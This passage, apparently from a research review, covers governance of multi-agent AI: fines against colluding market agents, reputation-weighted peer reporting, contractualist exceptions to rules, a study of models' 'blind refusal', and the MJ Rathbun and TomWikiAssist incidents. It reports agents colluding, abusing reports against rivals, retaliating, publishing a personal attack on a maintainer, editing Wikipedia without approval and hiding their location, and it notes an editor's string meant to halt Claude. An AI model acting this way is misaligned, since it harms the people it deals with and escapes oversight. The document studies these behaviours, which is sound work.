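- A public governance graph: a published document listed the states a firm could be in (active, warned, fined or suspended) and what moved it from one to another. After each round, a program checked the firms' output for signs of collusion and applied the penalties.

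Fines started at 35% of the round's profit and rose to 75% and then 100%. Warnings expired, and a fined firm could earn credits towards a lower fine by returning to competitive output.

The researchers graded collusion from 0 (none) to 4 (severe) by how far each firm specialised and how far one firm dominated each product, compared with normal competition.

| | No governance | Written constitution | Governance graph |
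|---|---|---|---|
| Average grade | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Mild (1) | 11.1% | 11.1% | 47.8% |
| Moderate (2) | 17.8% | 20.0% | 27.8% |
| Strong (3) | 21.1% | 24.4% | 18.9% |
| Severe (4) | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

The graph reduced collusion in all six pairings. The constitution had no consistent effect. The average grade fell from 3.20 to 2.40 with Grok-4 Fast but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 with GPT-5 Mini.

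In the fruit market, each firm earns an extra £356 a round by colluding. A 35% fine on £1,800 is £630, which outweighs this gain if firms are fined at least 56% of the times they collude. A 100% fine outweighs it if they are fined at least 20% of the time.

However, the sanctions were far from a complete deterrent. The institution took action in 81 of the 90 runs and issued 427 fines, nearly five per run. The agents behaved more like firms that adjust after being fined than firms that work out the penalties in advance. Each firm also received a notice every round with its status, the penalties and advice on recovery. Testing the notices without the fines would show how much of the improvement came from the reminders.

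The grades could also miss some kinds of collusion. If each firm in the fruit market sold 30 crates of each fruit, the price would be £70, the same as when they divide the market, and each would earn £1,500. But neither firm would specialise or dominate, so the grade would be 0. The program that issued the fines also looked for firms whose output stayed suspiciously similar, which might catch this. Total profits fell by 16% under the graph, but this figure includes the fines, so it doesn't show whether buyers got a better price.

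### When a written rule is enough

Instructions in a prompt can work, despite the results from the Cournot market. In *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (2026), Abdullah X gave a planning agent a confidential file and a choice of specialists. The rules always let the agent use a specialist inside its own organisation, but required approval to send the file to a better one outside. Going outside was worth 10 points without approval and 9 with it. The value of staying inside fell from 10 points to 2 across the scenarios.

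Agents with no rule in their prompt sent the file out improperly in 46 of 384 episodes. A brief rule reduced this to 27. A detailed rule, which explained among other things that converting the file didn't lift the restriction, reduced it to 0. Software that checked every action against the file's original permissions also prevented all violations, but it had to block attempts in 51 episodes, whereas agents with the detailed rule made no attempts.

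The two experiments probably had different results because the rules and temptations differed. Sending a file to another organisation is a definite act, and an agent that asked for approval gave up only a tenth of its payoff. Firms in the fruit market would give up a fifth of their profit in every round by competing. What they are doing wrong is also harder to see, because concentrating on the product you make most cheaply is normally good business. A clear instruction may therefore be enough to stop a purchasing agent from sharing one supplier's prices with another, but it may take outside monitoring to keep the agent from drifting into an arrangement with a rival's agent.

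### Sanctions that leave the offender unchanged

The firms in the Cournot market responded to fines because profit was their goal. In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) studied agents with less clear-cut motives by rebuilding a simulated town where agents talk, work and vote but can also steal, punch each other and set fire to buildings. They ran all the agents on a Grok model because the town of Grok agents had been the most violent in the original simulation.

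When victims could report crimes from anywhere, a signed record of every action proved 92% of the reports, compared with 42% when reports depended on witnesses. Crime was also lower with the record in four of five matched pairs of runs. But the sanctions didn't change the agents who received them. Half the time, a sanctioned agent committed another crime within one hour of game time. Offenders also retaliated against the agents who had reported them.

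Nearly all of this evidence concerns one agent, whose prompt encouraged crime. In the study where victims could report from anywhere, that agent committed at least 86% of the crimes and received 54 of the 57 sanctions. The result is weak evidence of how an ordinary agent would respond to a penalty. It does show that proof and punishment may not stop an agent whose instructions encourage it to break the rules, and a careless or dishonest company could easily deploy such an agent.

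When software refused criminal actions before they took effect, no run had any crime. The software refused 341 attempts over 18 runs. This result is unsurprising, since the software made the crimes impossible. The authors were also testing a system they had designed, though they registered their plans beforehand and published every run.

Markets can also remove the opportunity to cheat. *CoopEval* (2026) compared four ways of supporting cooperation: repeated dealings, reputation, contracts and mediation, in which agents may let a neutral party decide for them. Contracts and mediation worked best, according to *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026). Ng and Shen then built a barter market of 18 DeepSeek-V3 agents told to care only about themselves. An agent could accept a trade and keep the other side's goods without delivering its own.

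Mediation performed best of eight arrangements, ahead of paying to punish cheats. The mediator carried out both sides of any trade that agents handed to it. Ng and Shen then tried six versions of a prompt for hostile agents, and the most damaging lowered the honest agents' earnings by only 13.3%. But this mediator could see exactly what each side delivered, while in a real grocery trade somebody would still have to check the goods, for example whether strawberries were fresh.

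### Removing offenders through peer reports

An institution that can't prevent a violation or change the offender can still exclude the offender. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) tested exclusion in three competitive settings, where agents promoted products on social media, sought users' votes as chatbots, or fished from a shared lake. Each setting had written norms based on real policies, such as a ban on deceptive claims in advertising. Agents could report each other, and an agent the system removed earned nothing for the rest of the 15 rounds.

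Half the agents in each run were good and half were bad. Ye and Steinhardt fine-tuned some of the bad agents on harmful material unrelated to the simulations, such as bad medical advice. They gave the others prompts that ranged from an instruction to win at all costs to an explicit instruction to abuse the reporting system. Both kinds of bad agent broke the norms more often than good agents did and also misused reporting to get rid of competitors. As a result, a system that removed every reported agent often removed good agents about as fast as bad ones.

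Ye and Steinhardt compared this "Naive" system with four remedies:

- Checked: a small language model examines each report, and the system removes the accused agent only if the report holds up.
- Backfire: the same check applies, but the system removes the reporter if the report fails.
- RepVote: each agent has a reputation for accurate reporting. Reports against an agent add up, weighted by the reporters' reputations, and the system checks them only when the total reaches a threshold.
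- EscRepVote: this works like RepVote, but a false report lowers the reporter's reputation more than a valid one raises it, and each further false report lowers it by more than the last.

In RepVote, an agent with *v* valid reports and *f* false ones has the reputation

$$\rho = \frac{\alpha + v}{\alpha + \beta + v + f}$$

With α = 2 and β = 1, a new agent starts at 2/3, which is also the threshold for a check. An agent that has filed four valid and four false reports has a reputation of 6/11, or about 0.55, hardly lower than at the start. It could go on mixing valid and false reports indefinitely.

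If each false report counts three times (*k* = 3), the reputation falls to 6/19, or 0.32. EscRepVote also multiplies the penalty by 1 for the first false report, 2 for the second and so on:

$$\rho = \frac{\alpha + v}{\alpha + \beta + v + k(1 + 2 + \dots + f)}$$

The four false reports now add 3 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) = 30 to the denominator, so the reputation is 6/37, or 0.16. Two reports from agents with a reputation of 0.55 would trigger a check, but agents with a reputation of 0.16 would have to send five.

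Ye and Steinhardt scored each system by how many violators it removed for a given rate of wrongful removals. A system that scores 1 does no better than removing agents at random, and higher scores are better. The last two rows are calculated from their results.

| Setting and bad agents | Naive | Checked | Backfire | RepVote | EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social media, fine-tuned | 1.33 | 1.89 | 1.95 | 2.30 | 2.76 |
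| Social media, told to win | 1.97 | 3.38 | 1.73 | 3.26 | 3.25 |
| Social media, abuse hinted | 1.14 | 1.89 | 2.13 | 2.22 | 2.43 |
| Social media, abuse explicit | 0.91 | 1.34 | 3.00 | 1.63 | 1.94 |
| Chatbots, fine-tuned | 1.10 | 1.89 | 0.72 | 1.41 | 2.39 |
| Chatbots, told to win | 2.18 | 5.07 | 3.87 | 3.35 | 3.93 |
| Chatbots, abuse hinted | 1.05 | 2.15 | 5.80 | 3.16 | 4.16 |
| Chatbots, abuse explicit | 0.74 | 1.36 | 6.83 | 1.62 | 1.83 |
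| Fishing, fine-tuned | 3.14 | 3.76 | 4.23 | 7.65 | 4.47 |
| Fishing, told to win | 0.81 | 1.24 | 1.62 | 1.25 | 1.91 |
| Fishing, abuse hinted | 0.97 | 1.15 | 2.00 | 1.52 | 1.77 |
| Fishing, abuse explicit | 0.92 | 0.92 | 2.45 | 1.56 | 2.23 |
| Average | 1.36 | 2.17 | 3.03 | 2.58 | 2.76 |
| Lowest | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 1.25 | 1.77 |

EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 conditions, and Ye and Steinhardt recommend it to designers who don't know what kind of bad agent to expect. Backfire has a higher average but did worse than chance against the fine-tuned chatbots, so the case for EscRepVote depends on avoiding failures like that. Backfire works extremely well when bad agents lie constantly, because every lie can get them removed. When they lie less often, it matters more that Backfire also removes honest agents for mistaken reports.

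The escalating penalty also has a drawback that does not show up within 15 rounds. Suppose an honest agent is right in 90% of its reports. Its reputation is 0.67 after 20 reports, 0.55 after 40 and 0.36 after 100. A trade association that used this formula for years would have to let old mistakes lapse, or it would end up disregarding its most active honest members.

### Are sanctions enough without good motives?

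Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues argue that safety in groups of agents can come from the institution instead of the agents' values. If the expected fines are high enough, even an agent that would otherwise collude follows the rules because it earns more that way. This approach is attractive because a regulator can publish and inspect a schedule of fines but can't easily inspect a model's values.

Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, argue that sanctions can't do the whole job because a contract or fine can respond only to what somebody can verify. Suppose two firms' agents build software together. A contract can require both to take part, but it can't penalise low effort that looks the same as high effort from outside. Huang and colleagues define the resulting loss as

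$$\Delta(M) = \mathbb{E}_{\omega}\bigl[\,W^*(\omega) - \overline{W}(M, \omega)\,\bigr]$$

Here ω is the situation, *W\** is the highest total payoff possible in it, and the barred term is the highest total that self-interested agents can sustain under the rules *M*. They prove that this loss is above zero for every set of rules the contract language allows if, in some situations that really occur, no such rules can make the best outcome stable.

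That condition already contains much of the conclusion. Huang and colleagues accept that it fails when a contract can cover everything relevant, or when payments of any size can be tied to the right outcome. The remaining dispute is over how much important conduct is impossible to check.

One proposal is to use prosocial agents, which add the group's total payoff, with weight λ, to their own. Suppose extra effort lowers an agent's payoff by 3 and produces a benefit of 4, which it shares equally with a partner. The agent ends up 1 worse off, so a selfish agent doesn't make the effort. But the total payoff rises by 1, so an agent with λ above 1 does.

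Huang and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.1 Fast, in games with hidden effort. The table gives the average efficiency score for one of these games, a prisoner's dilemma. A score of 100 means that the agents always reached the best joint outcome.

| | Selfish instructions | No special instructions | Prosocial instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | 0.0 | 9.2 | 99.5 |
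| Contract without enforcement | 10.4 | 88.7 | 100.0 |
| Contract enforced by software | 38.9 | 87.3 | 99.9 |

Under the enforced contract, selfish agents mostly cooperated where the software could check them and saved effort where it couldn't. This supports the argument about hidden conduct. The results in the right-hand column are less impressive because they mainly show that a model can pursue the group's total payoff when prompted to.

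The middle column is the most interesting for institutions. With no special instructions and no contract, most of the models behaved almost selfishly. Once they had agreed on a contract, they came close to the best outcome, even though they knew nobody would enforce it. The agents seem to have kept a rule because they had agreed to it, since neither fear of sanctions nor a general concern for others explains this well. This motive resembles the violation cost in Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's model, but one-shot games with imaginary payoffs can't show how well it would hold up against a large bribe.

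Prosocial motives are not always enough. Huang and colleagues point out that a single selfish agent can exploit a prosocial group until cooperation collapses, so prosocial agents need sanctions to protect them or some way to verify each other's motives. In the fruit market, if each firm's agent cared about the other firm's profit as much as its own, the two would divide the market, because that gives them the highest joint profit. Concern for others prevents this only if it includes the buyers.

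The two positions therefore conflict less than their titles suggest. Sanctions can probably keep a purchasing agent to rules that specify a date or an amount, such as paying invoices on time. They do much less to support a duty to deal "fairly", since an agent can press a supplier hard without leaving evidence for an auditor to find. For duties like that, it matters whether the agent has some other motive to comply.

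### Populations of good and bad agents

Ye and Steinhardt acknowledge that dividing agents into good and bad is a simplification. A company's agent is more likely to follow most rules most of the time and break one when the gain is large. Their scores measure which agents the system removes, so they don't show whether the threat of removal would make such an agent behave better.

The share of removals that are justified also depends heavily on how many agents break the rules. Suppose a system removes 60% of violators and 20% of compliant agents. In a group of 100 with 50 violators, it removes 30 violators and 10 compliant agents, so three-quarters of its removals are justified. If only five of the 100 are violators, it removes three of them and 19 compliant agents. The 20% rate would probably be lower in the second group, because fewer agents would file malicious reports, but honest mistakes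 and errors by the checker would remain. A trade association therefore couldn't use the published scores to predict how many of its expulsions would be justified.

Ye and Steinhardt's broader lessons should carry over better. It makes sense to check reports before acting on them and to track who files false ones, whatever the share of bad agents. Removing an agent, however, works only if registries or something similar stop it from coming back under a new name.

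A closer test of deterrence would give every agent the same ordinary instructions and vary how much it gains from a violation. Abdullah X did something similar by making the compliant internal route less and less attractive. Among agents that had no rule in their prompts, the share that sent the file out improperly rose from 0% to 20.8%. Repeating this with agents that are told the rule, and with sanctions of different sizes, would show how much an otherwise well-behaved agent must stand to gain before it breaks the rule.

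## When should an agent depart from a norm it has learned?

An agent that reliably follows its group's norms will also follow the bad ones. Some norms are merely useless, like the ban on moving while facing east that emerged in the orchard. Others harm the people who follow them, and punishment can keep almost any such norm in force. A norm can also benefit everyone in the group but harm outsiders, such as when two firms divide a market and their customers pay more.

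Bicchieri and Fukui (1999) point out in *The Great Illusion* that bad norms don't reliably die out by themselves. Their examples include discrimination against women and black people, revenge in some Mediterranean countries, and the bribes that firms pay to win public contracts where corruption is endemic. Many people dislike the bribery, but it continues. Bicchieri and Fukui reject the idea that people keep such norms in the mistaken belief that the norms are good or efficient.

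### Why unpopular norms persist

People often assume that their own view is unpopular when many others share it, which psychologists call pluralistic ignorance. It can trap a society in a harmful or outdated norm, according to Gavrilets, Karl and Gelfand (2026) in *The cultural evolution of pluralistic ignorance*. Suppose every buyer in a trade privately thinks it is wrong to demand free stock from new suppliers. Each sees the others demanding it, concludes that they approve, and keeps quiet. Because nobody objects, they all go on believing that the others approve.

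Even people who reason carefully can misjudge what others want. Neill's *Cascade Effects in Heterogeneous Populations* models people who want to follow the established norm and use Bayes' rule to infer from others' choices what most people prefer. The majority can end up doing something they dislike because they wrongly believe that most others want it.

A newcomer like the orchard's learner would pick up such a norm and strengthen it. The learner infers norms from what people give up, and people who dislike a norm give up more by following it. In the apple example, ten refusals convinced the newcomer. If each apple were worth 2 to the neighbours instead of 1, and the violation cost stayed at 1, eight would be enough. So the more people would like to break a norm they still keep, the faster the learner becomes sure of it. The learner then follows the norm itself, and the next newcomer counts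 it as one more supporter.

The learner is right that the norm is in force, but it can't tell that the members would be glad to drop the norm unless it asks them. A purchasing agent could ask people in confidence and publish the totals, and Gavrilets and colleagues include sharing accurate information among the remedies for "loose" cultures, whose norms are flexible. Sharing this information won't always work. *‘Everybody’s doing it’* (2020) describes a rival view, that a bad norm can survive even when people know what others want, because nobody gains by changing alone. If a whole trade still pays by posted cheque, every firm may prefer bank transfers and know that the others do too, but the first to switch will have nobody to deal with.

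### What if everyone felt free to do it?

An agent that breaks norms whenever they look bad to it will make mistakes, because it's easy to find a reason why a rule shouldn't apply in one's own case. A common check is to ask what would happen if everybody did the same. *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2020) calls this universalisation and refines the question to what would happen if everyone felt free to do it. Society would collapse if everyone became a dentist, but dentistry isn't wrong, because few people want to be dentists even though everyone feels free to become one.

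In their main experiment, 20 holidaymakers fish in a lake, and a new hook would let each of them catch far more. One or two people can use it without harm, but if more than seven do, the fish will die out. John wants to use the hook and knows that nobody else will. His plan was acceptable to 76% of participants when they read that nobody else was interested in the hook, but to only 44% when they read that all the others would like to use it but held back for the sake of the fish. In another comparison, where everyone was interested, 51% accepted the plan if heavy use would destroy the fish, and 93% did if no amount of use would. John does no harm in any of these versions, so participants weren't just judging the outcome.

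Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues express the probability that someone finds an act acceptable as

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,\tau[U(0)-U(n_i)]+\beta}}$$

*U*(0) is everyone's total welfare if nobody takes the action, and *U*(*n*ᵢ) is the total if all *n*ᵢ people who would like to take it do so. τ measures how much the difference between these totals matters to the person judging, and β measures a general leaning towards yes or no.

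Most participants didn't reason like this. When each judged several versions, 55% accepted John's plan every time and 18% never did. Only the remaining 27% changed their answers, mostly when the number of interested people became large enough to harm the fish. The experiments are therefore good evidence that some people use the test, but they can't show that it gives the right answer.

### A glass of water

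A deli queue is a good test because the rule is simple. In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) observe that a customer who just wants tap water can usually go straight to the counter, while one buying a soda can't, even if both would delay the queue equally.

Universalisation, or considering what would happen if everyone who could claim an exception did so, explains why a customer who only wants water may go to the front of a queue but one making a quick purchase may not. Suppose each order takes two minutes, five people are waiting, and six customers an hour want water, which takes ten seconds to pour. If all six go to the front, each saves a ten-minute wait and together they delay the queue by a minute an hour. But nearly everyone in the queue is there to buy something, so if anyone making a quick purchase could go to the front, most of them could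 claim the exception and the queue would stop working.

Awad and colleagues analysed 301 people's answers about 25 reasons for jumping a queue. Participants' verdicts were most closely related to their estimates of what would happen if everyone in that situation jumped the queue, and less closely to their other estimates, such as how the people waiting would be affected. A rule exempting anyone who isn't using the main service didn't fit the answers, because opinions varied by degree instead of splitting into allowed and forbidden.

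The purpose of the queue also matters. Roughly, it is to give the reward to those who wait. A customer who has already queued for lunch and skips the line for some water isn't getting a reward without waiting. White, Bhui and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Moral flexibility in applying queuing norms can be explained by contractualist principles*, using stories about children queuing for a snack. One child already has a snack and only wants a napkin. Another waited a full turn but got a bag with half the cookies crushed.

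They also considered when self-interested people would agree to let somebody in. Anyone who does so today loses a little time but can expect the same favour when they are in a hurry themselves. If serving each person takes equally long, such an arrangement can last when

$$\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\ \ge\ \frac{c_L}{c_H-c_L}\cdot\frac{1}{\alpha(1-\alpha)}$$

Here δ is the weight people give to the next time they queue, α is the share of people in a hurry, and *c*ₕ and *c*ₗ measure how bad waiting is for those who are in a hurry and those who aren't. With δ at 0.95 and one person in ten in a hurry, everyone gains from the arrangement if waiting is at least 1.6 times as bad for the person in a hurry. If only one in a hundred is in a hurry, it must be 6.3 times as bad, because people will rarely need the favour back. Water takes less time to serve than lunch, which should make agreement easier.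 The predictions of a model that combines this condition with the queue's purpose correlated above 0.9 with people's average judgments, but White and colleagues had fitted the model to those same judgments.

People also care about actual harm. In *When it is not out of line to get out of line*, Kwon, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) showed participants 39 animated scenes in which eight characters queue for water and one leaves the queue to fetch it directly. No participant condemned this every time. The judgments of 64% of participants depended on what would happen if all eight did the same, and those of 59% depended on whether others lost their place. In one scene, a character enters a narrow path ahead of the others. This raises total welfare and hardly delays anyone, but participants still judged it wrong, apparently because the path would jam if everyone tried it.

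Sydney Levine co-wrote all four of these studies. Two of them recruited almost only people from the United States, so they may not describe how people elsewhere judge queue-jumping. The method should carry over better than the verdicts. Suppose a small supplier that can't pay its staff asks the supermarket's purchasing agent to pay its invoice ahead of others. Nearly every supplier would like to be paid early, so the exception is safe only if the agent limits it to firms that can prove they are in trouble.

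### When to think again

An agent can't work through every invoice like this. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) suggests how it could save effort. Contractualism is the view that people should act on rules that everyone affected would agree to under fair conditions. The proposed agent treats the rules it has learned as the stored results of earlier agreements and follows them in familiar cases. If a case is unusual or the stakes are high, it simulates a new negotiation between the people affected, or asks them.

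More formally, the agent picks the method *m* that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\,\prod_{i=1}^{N}\Delta u_i(x_m)\;-\;C(m,x_m)\Bigr]$$

where *x*ₘ is the arrangement that the method leads to, Δ*u*ᵢ is what person *i* gains compared with no cooperation, and *C* is the cost of using the method. The gains are multiplied together, so an arrangement that gives one person 10 and the other nothing scores 0, while one that gives them 4 and 3 scores 12. As an illustration, suppose that in a routine case the rule scores 10 at a cost of 1, and a simulated negotiation scores 12 at a cost of 4. The rule is better, by 9 to 8. In an unusual case where the rule scores only 2, the negotiation is better, by 8 to 1. The difficulty is that the agent has to estimate these scores before it has done the thinking.

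The researchers tested the idea by giving language models 240 cases, such as whether to open a protected file belonging to a research partner whom nobody can reach. In half the cases, everyone involved would gain if the agent broke a rule. Models told to apply rules wrote little and did badly on that half. Models told to simulate a negotiation were nearly always right but wrote the most. Models told to choose between the two methods wrote an amount in between and were usually right.

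These results show that models can carry out the method, but not that the method is right, because the researchers used the same contractualist reasoning to decide which answers were correct. A simulated agreement is also not a real one, and the absent partner may have locked the file for a reason the agent doesn't know.

### A rule's purpose and its wording

Even a short rule can mean more than its literal wording. Levine, Franklin and colleagues give the example of a sign that reads "emergency vehicles only". An ordinary car carrying a doctor to the emergency may be allowed in, while an ambulance whose driver is visiting a friend may not be.

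*Full-Stack Alignment*, published in December 2025, argues that the usual ways of giving values to machines lose this kind of information. A ranking of preferences records what people choose but not why. Written principles such as "be helpful" leave an AI to work out whether being helpful includes giving a student the answers to a take-home exam. The paper proposes "thick models of value", which store a norm together with the reasons people have for it and the practice it belongs to. These models should also let an agent tell a real norm from a passing trend, and an improvement in a norm from drift.

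One of its examples is an AI moderator that enforces a ban on slurs so rigidly that it bans members of a minority who use the word to affirm their own identity. A moderator that had also learned the reason for the ban could assess whether the people the ban protects would accept this use of the word. A purchasing agent that has learned only the words "no gifts from suppliers" may refuse a free sample of strawberries that it needs for a quality check. If it has also learned that the rule exists to prevent bribery, it can accept the sample and record it.

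The proposal is still mostly theoretical, as *Full-Stack Alignment* acknowledges, and has few working implementations. Missing structure also may not be the main problem. A current language model can probably explain the purpose of a gift ban from its wording alone, but models often fail to act on such an understanding.

### Blind refusal

In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) tested whether models would help people get round rules that don't deserve obedience. They used a language model to generate 1,290 requests, including a comparison set about fair rules. The bad rules included housing policies that discriminated against families and workplace rules changed retroactively. In one case, a journalist wanted to get round an authoritarian government's censorship. The researchers gave these requests to 18 model versions that were current in early 2026.

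The models helped with 24.6% of requests to get around bad rules and 4.2% of requests to get around good ones. In 57.5% of the bad-rule cases, the response discussed whether the rule deserved to be obeyed, though the true share is probably lower because the model that graded the responses found such discussion more often than human reviewers did. Most of the responses that included this discussion still refused to help. Pattison and colleagues call this pattern blind refusal.

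Some refusals were reasonable. More than half of the bad-rule requests asked for potentially dangerous knowledge, such as how to break into computer systems. Among requests that did not, models helped break bad rules about 40% of the time and good rules 7% of the time. The researchers also counted an answer as a refusal if it explained how to appeal a rule but not how to break it. That advice may be the better help for someone with an unfair landlord, but it is no use to the censored journalist.

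Versions of GPT-5.4 helped with 7.7% to 10.8% of requests to get around bad rules. Grok-4 helped with 58.0% of these requests, but also with 33.5% of requests to get around good rules. Claude and Gemini were best at telling the two apart, though no model often helped people get around bad rules while rarely helping them get around good ones.

In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, an essay about this research, Lazar blames the training that models receive after they have learned from text and, in OpenAI's case, the company's written specification for its models. He suggests that training models to obey their own rules makes them enforce other people's rules too readily. If so, developers who train agents to comply with norms may also be making them worse at recognising exceptions. His explanation is plausible because the models could often identify what was wrong with a rule. But the study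 didn't compare different ways of training the same model, so it can't confirm the cause. It also tested models' advice, not how they act when a bad rule applies to them.

### The case for keeping the rules anyway

Most rules that people want to get round are probably worth keeping. Suppose 95 of every 100 such requests concern good rules. At the average rates in the study, a model would help people get round about one bad rule and four good ones, so over three-quarters of its help would undermine good rules. At Grok-4's rates, it would help with about three bad rules and 32 good ones. Wrongly helping with a small share of requests about good rules can therefore do more harm than wrongly refusing a large share of those about bad rules, unless the bad rules are much more serious.

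An agent that decides for itself which rules to follow is also harder to predict, and suppliers can't plan around exceptions that depend on its private reasoning. Current models don't judge consistently enough to remove this worry. Lazar and two colleagues had models choose between pairs of statements, then improved one statement in small steps. A consistent model should choose that statement at least as often after each improvement. The best models scored only 70% to 80%. Lazar concludes that developers should make models' judgment more coherent, since no list of rules can cover everything an agent will meet. That is a reasonable long-term aim, but it doesn't justify giving today's agents much freedom to make exceptions.

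Mistakes are more dangerous when many agents run on the same model. Suppose each of 1,000 human buyers independently has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding that a payment rule doesn't apply this month. About 50 will break it, and the rule will probably survive. If the buyers are 1,000 copies of one model that reason identically from the same facts, there is a 5% chance that all of them will break it at once. The average number of violations is the same in both cases, but 1,000 violations in a single month could end the rule.

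Copies of one model also have a special reason to universalise, or ask "what if everyone did this?", because if one copy decides to do something, the others probably will too. John could use the new hook safely because nobody else was going to. If all 20 people at the lake had left the decision to copies of one model, an argument that convinced one copy would probably have convinced the rest, and the fish would have died out. Asking the question helps less when the copies share a mistake about the facts, such as how many fish are left.

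These arguments apply most strongly to secret exceptions. If a supermarket's purchasing agent openly refuses to pay a customary bribe, then even if the refusal is a mistake, the supermarket loses a deal and its managers know why. If the agent secretly stops following a payment rule because it considers the rule obsolete, suppliers may lose money for months before anyone notices. Agents should therefore need much stronger grounds to break a rule secretly than to refuse openly or ask somebody first.

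### Whose norms, and who decides?

Sometimes an agent can't follow one group's norm without breaking another's. Suppose a supermarket forbids its buyers to accept gifts, but a supplier comes from a place where refusing a gift is an insult. Asking what would happen if everyone accepted gifts doesn't settle the question, because the answer depends on whether "everyone" means the supermarket's buyers or the supplier's community. Simulating a negotiation between the two sides may help more, because it can reveal an option that respects both norms. For example, the agent might accept the gift on the company's behalf, record it and give it to charity.

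But a simulated negotiation can favour whoever is already stronger. Suppose a supermarket and a small farm can earn £100 between them from a deal. If neither has an alternative, the product of their gains is highest when each gets £50. If the supermarket could earn £60 elsewhere, only what it gets above £60 counts as a gain, so the product is highest when it gets £80 and the farm gets £20. Levine, Franklin and colleagues note that designers could use a different standard, such as what nobody could reasonably reject. Who takes part matters at least as much, since the two fruit sellers would agree to divide their market if nobody spoke for the buyers.

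Somebody therefore has to choose the standard and the participants. Levine, Franklin and colleagues would take many rules from democratic processes and local communities, and would let people steer their own agents as long as the agents don't severely or permanently harm others. *Full-Stack Alignment* describes an experiment in which people told a language model what they pay attention to in a hard decision and then judged which of these values were wiser in particular situations. The researchers combined the answers into a "moral graph". In a representative sample of Americans, 89% thought the process and its result were fair, even if their own value didn't win. This is encouraging for decisions within one country, but people elsewhere, such as a supplier in Kenya or Peru, had no say.

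Disputes between groups are also harder than the cases researchers have tested models on. Pattison and colleagues kept only rules that a moderate, impartial person would immediately recognise as unjust, so their results don't show how models handle rules that reasonable people disagree about. In such disputes, an agent should usually follow the procedure the groups already accept for settling them, even if its own simulation favours one side. People can challenge a ruling by a court or trade body much more easily than a negotiation that took place only inside a model.

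## What must institutions provide for AI agents to follow their rules?

In February 2026, an AI agent that called itself MJ Rathbun offered a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a charting library downloaded about 130 million times a month. The volunteers who maintain matplotlib had received so many poor AI-written contributions that they now required a human to take part in any new code and show that they understood it. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh, one of the maintainers, describes closing the agent's request as routine. The agent then searched the web for information about him and published a post that accused him of prejudice and insecurity and included some invented details. It later apologised but kept sending code to other projects.

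The agent had also missed a custom. As Willison (2026) notes, the task it chose was labeled "Good first issue", which software projects commonly use for easy jobs that new contributors can learn from. The agent's post argued that only the quality of the code should matter, but the project also benefits when a newcomer learns something from the task.

The agent's operator later came forward anonymously. Shambaugh reports in a follow-up post that the operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and supervised it very little. When the agent passed on comments from other people, the operator usually replied with messages such as "you respond, dont ask me". The file that set the agent's personality included the line "Don't stand down", but it did not call for personal attacks. Shambaugh puts the odds that the agent wrote the post without direction at 75%, that the operator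 directed or approved it at 20%, and that a human was posing as an agent at 5%. The case is therefore uncertain evidence of what agents do by themselves. Whichever explanation is true, the maintainers could not find the person responsible, who kept the agent running for six days after the attack.

Wikipedia had a similar case a few weeks later. It requires approval for bots, and its guidelines at the time banned using AI to write new articles from scratch. An account called TomWikiAssist created several articles anyway. According to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, volunteers recognised the AI writing on 6 March, and the agent admitted that it ran on Anthropic's Claude. One editor posted a string of characters designed to make Claude models stop responding, and another blocked the account.

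Days later, the editor who had blocked it asked about its purpose. The agent replied at length and gave its operator's supposed name. Another editor tried the string again, this time without effect, and the agent filed a complaint citing Wikipedia's rules on civility, harassment and personal attacks. Editors then stopped it from writing even on its own talk page. In its own account, *The Interrogation* (TomWikiAssist, 2026), the agent concedes that it had never applied for the approval it needed first, and calls the block "Fair".

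Wikipedia's editors tightened their rules the same month. The new guideline bans using AI "to generate or rewrite" articles, with exceptions for copy-editing and translation, according to Semafor's *Wikipedia bans use of AI to ‘generate or rewrite’ articles* (2026). Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed it, said one reason was agents that can "run wild 24 hours per day", according to Reporters' Lab's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*. But a stricter rule doesn't help editors find the agents. Wikipedia's older rule against bot-like editing was aimed at fast, high-volume accounts, and an AI agent can easily edit at a human pace. On 19 March, editors reported a second suspected agent, which ignored warnings and used home internet connections to hide its location. Later in 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation investigated its own sites and found activity by "rogue" OpenAI agents,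 according to Willison.

Both communities had clear rules and members willing to enforce them, but they had trouble telling which contributors were agents and who ran those agents. Blocking an account stopped that account but did not necessarily affect its operator.

### Knowing who is behind an agent

Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, proposes that the law require AI agents to register, much as companies must. A company's public registration lists its name and an address where someone will accept legal papers, so a supplier with an unpaid bill doesn't have to track down the shareholders. Registration would likewise give an agent a lasting public identity. If lawmakers decided that the agent's user or developer should be liable, the record would link the agent to that person or business.

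States have long given people official identities. Hadfield and Koh (2025) mention in *An Economy of AI Agents* that the Qin dynasty imposed surnames in the fourth century BCE to help it collect taxes, and that in ancient Athens only registered citizens could own land or enforce a contract in court. A register becomes necessary when people trade with strangers rather than with neighbors they know, and an AI agent is a stranger to nearly everyone it deals with.

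In Hadfield's proposal, anyone dealing with an agent would have to check its registration, as employers check that a new employee may legally work. Revoking the registration would act as an off-switch, because nobody could lawfully do business with the agent. The legal duty would avoid much of the difficulty of organising a voluntary boycott, in which each participant has a reason to leave the punishing to others. For example, if a supplier would earn £20 from an unregistered agent's order but face a one-in-ten chance of a £500 fine, the supplier does better to refuse, because the expected fine is £50.

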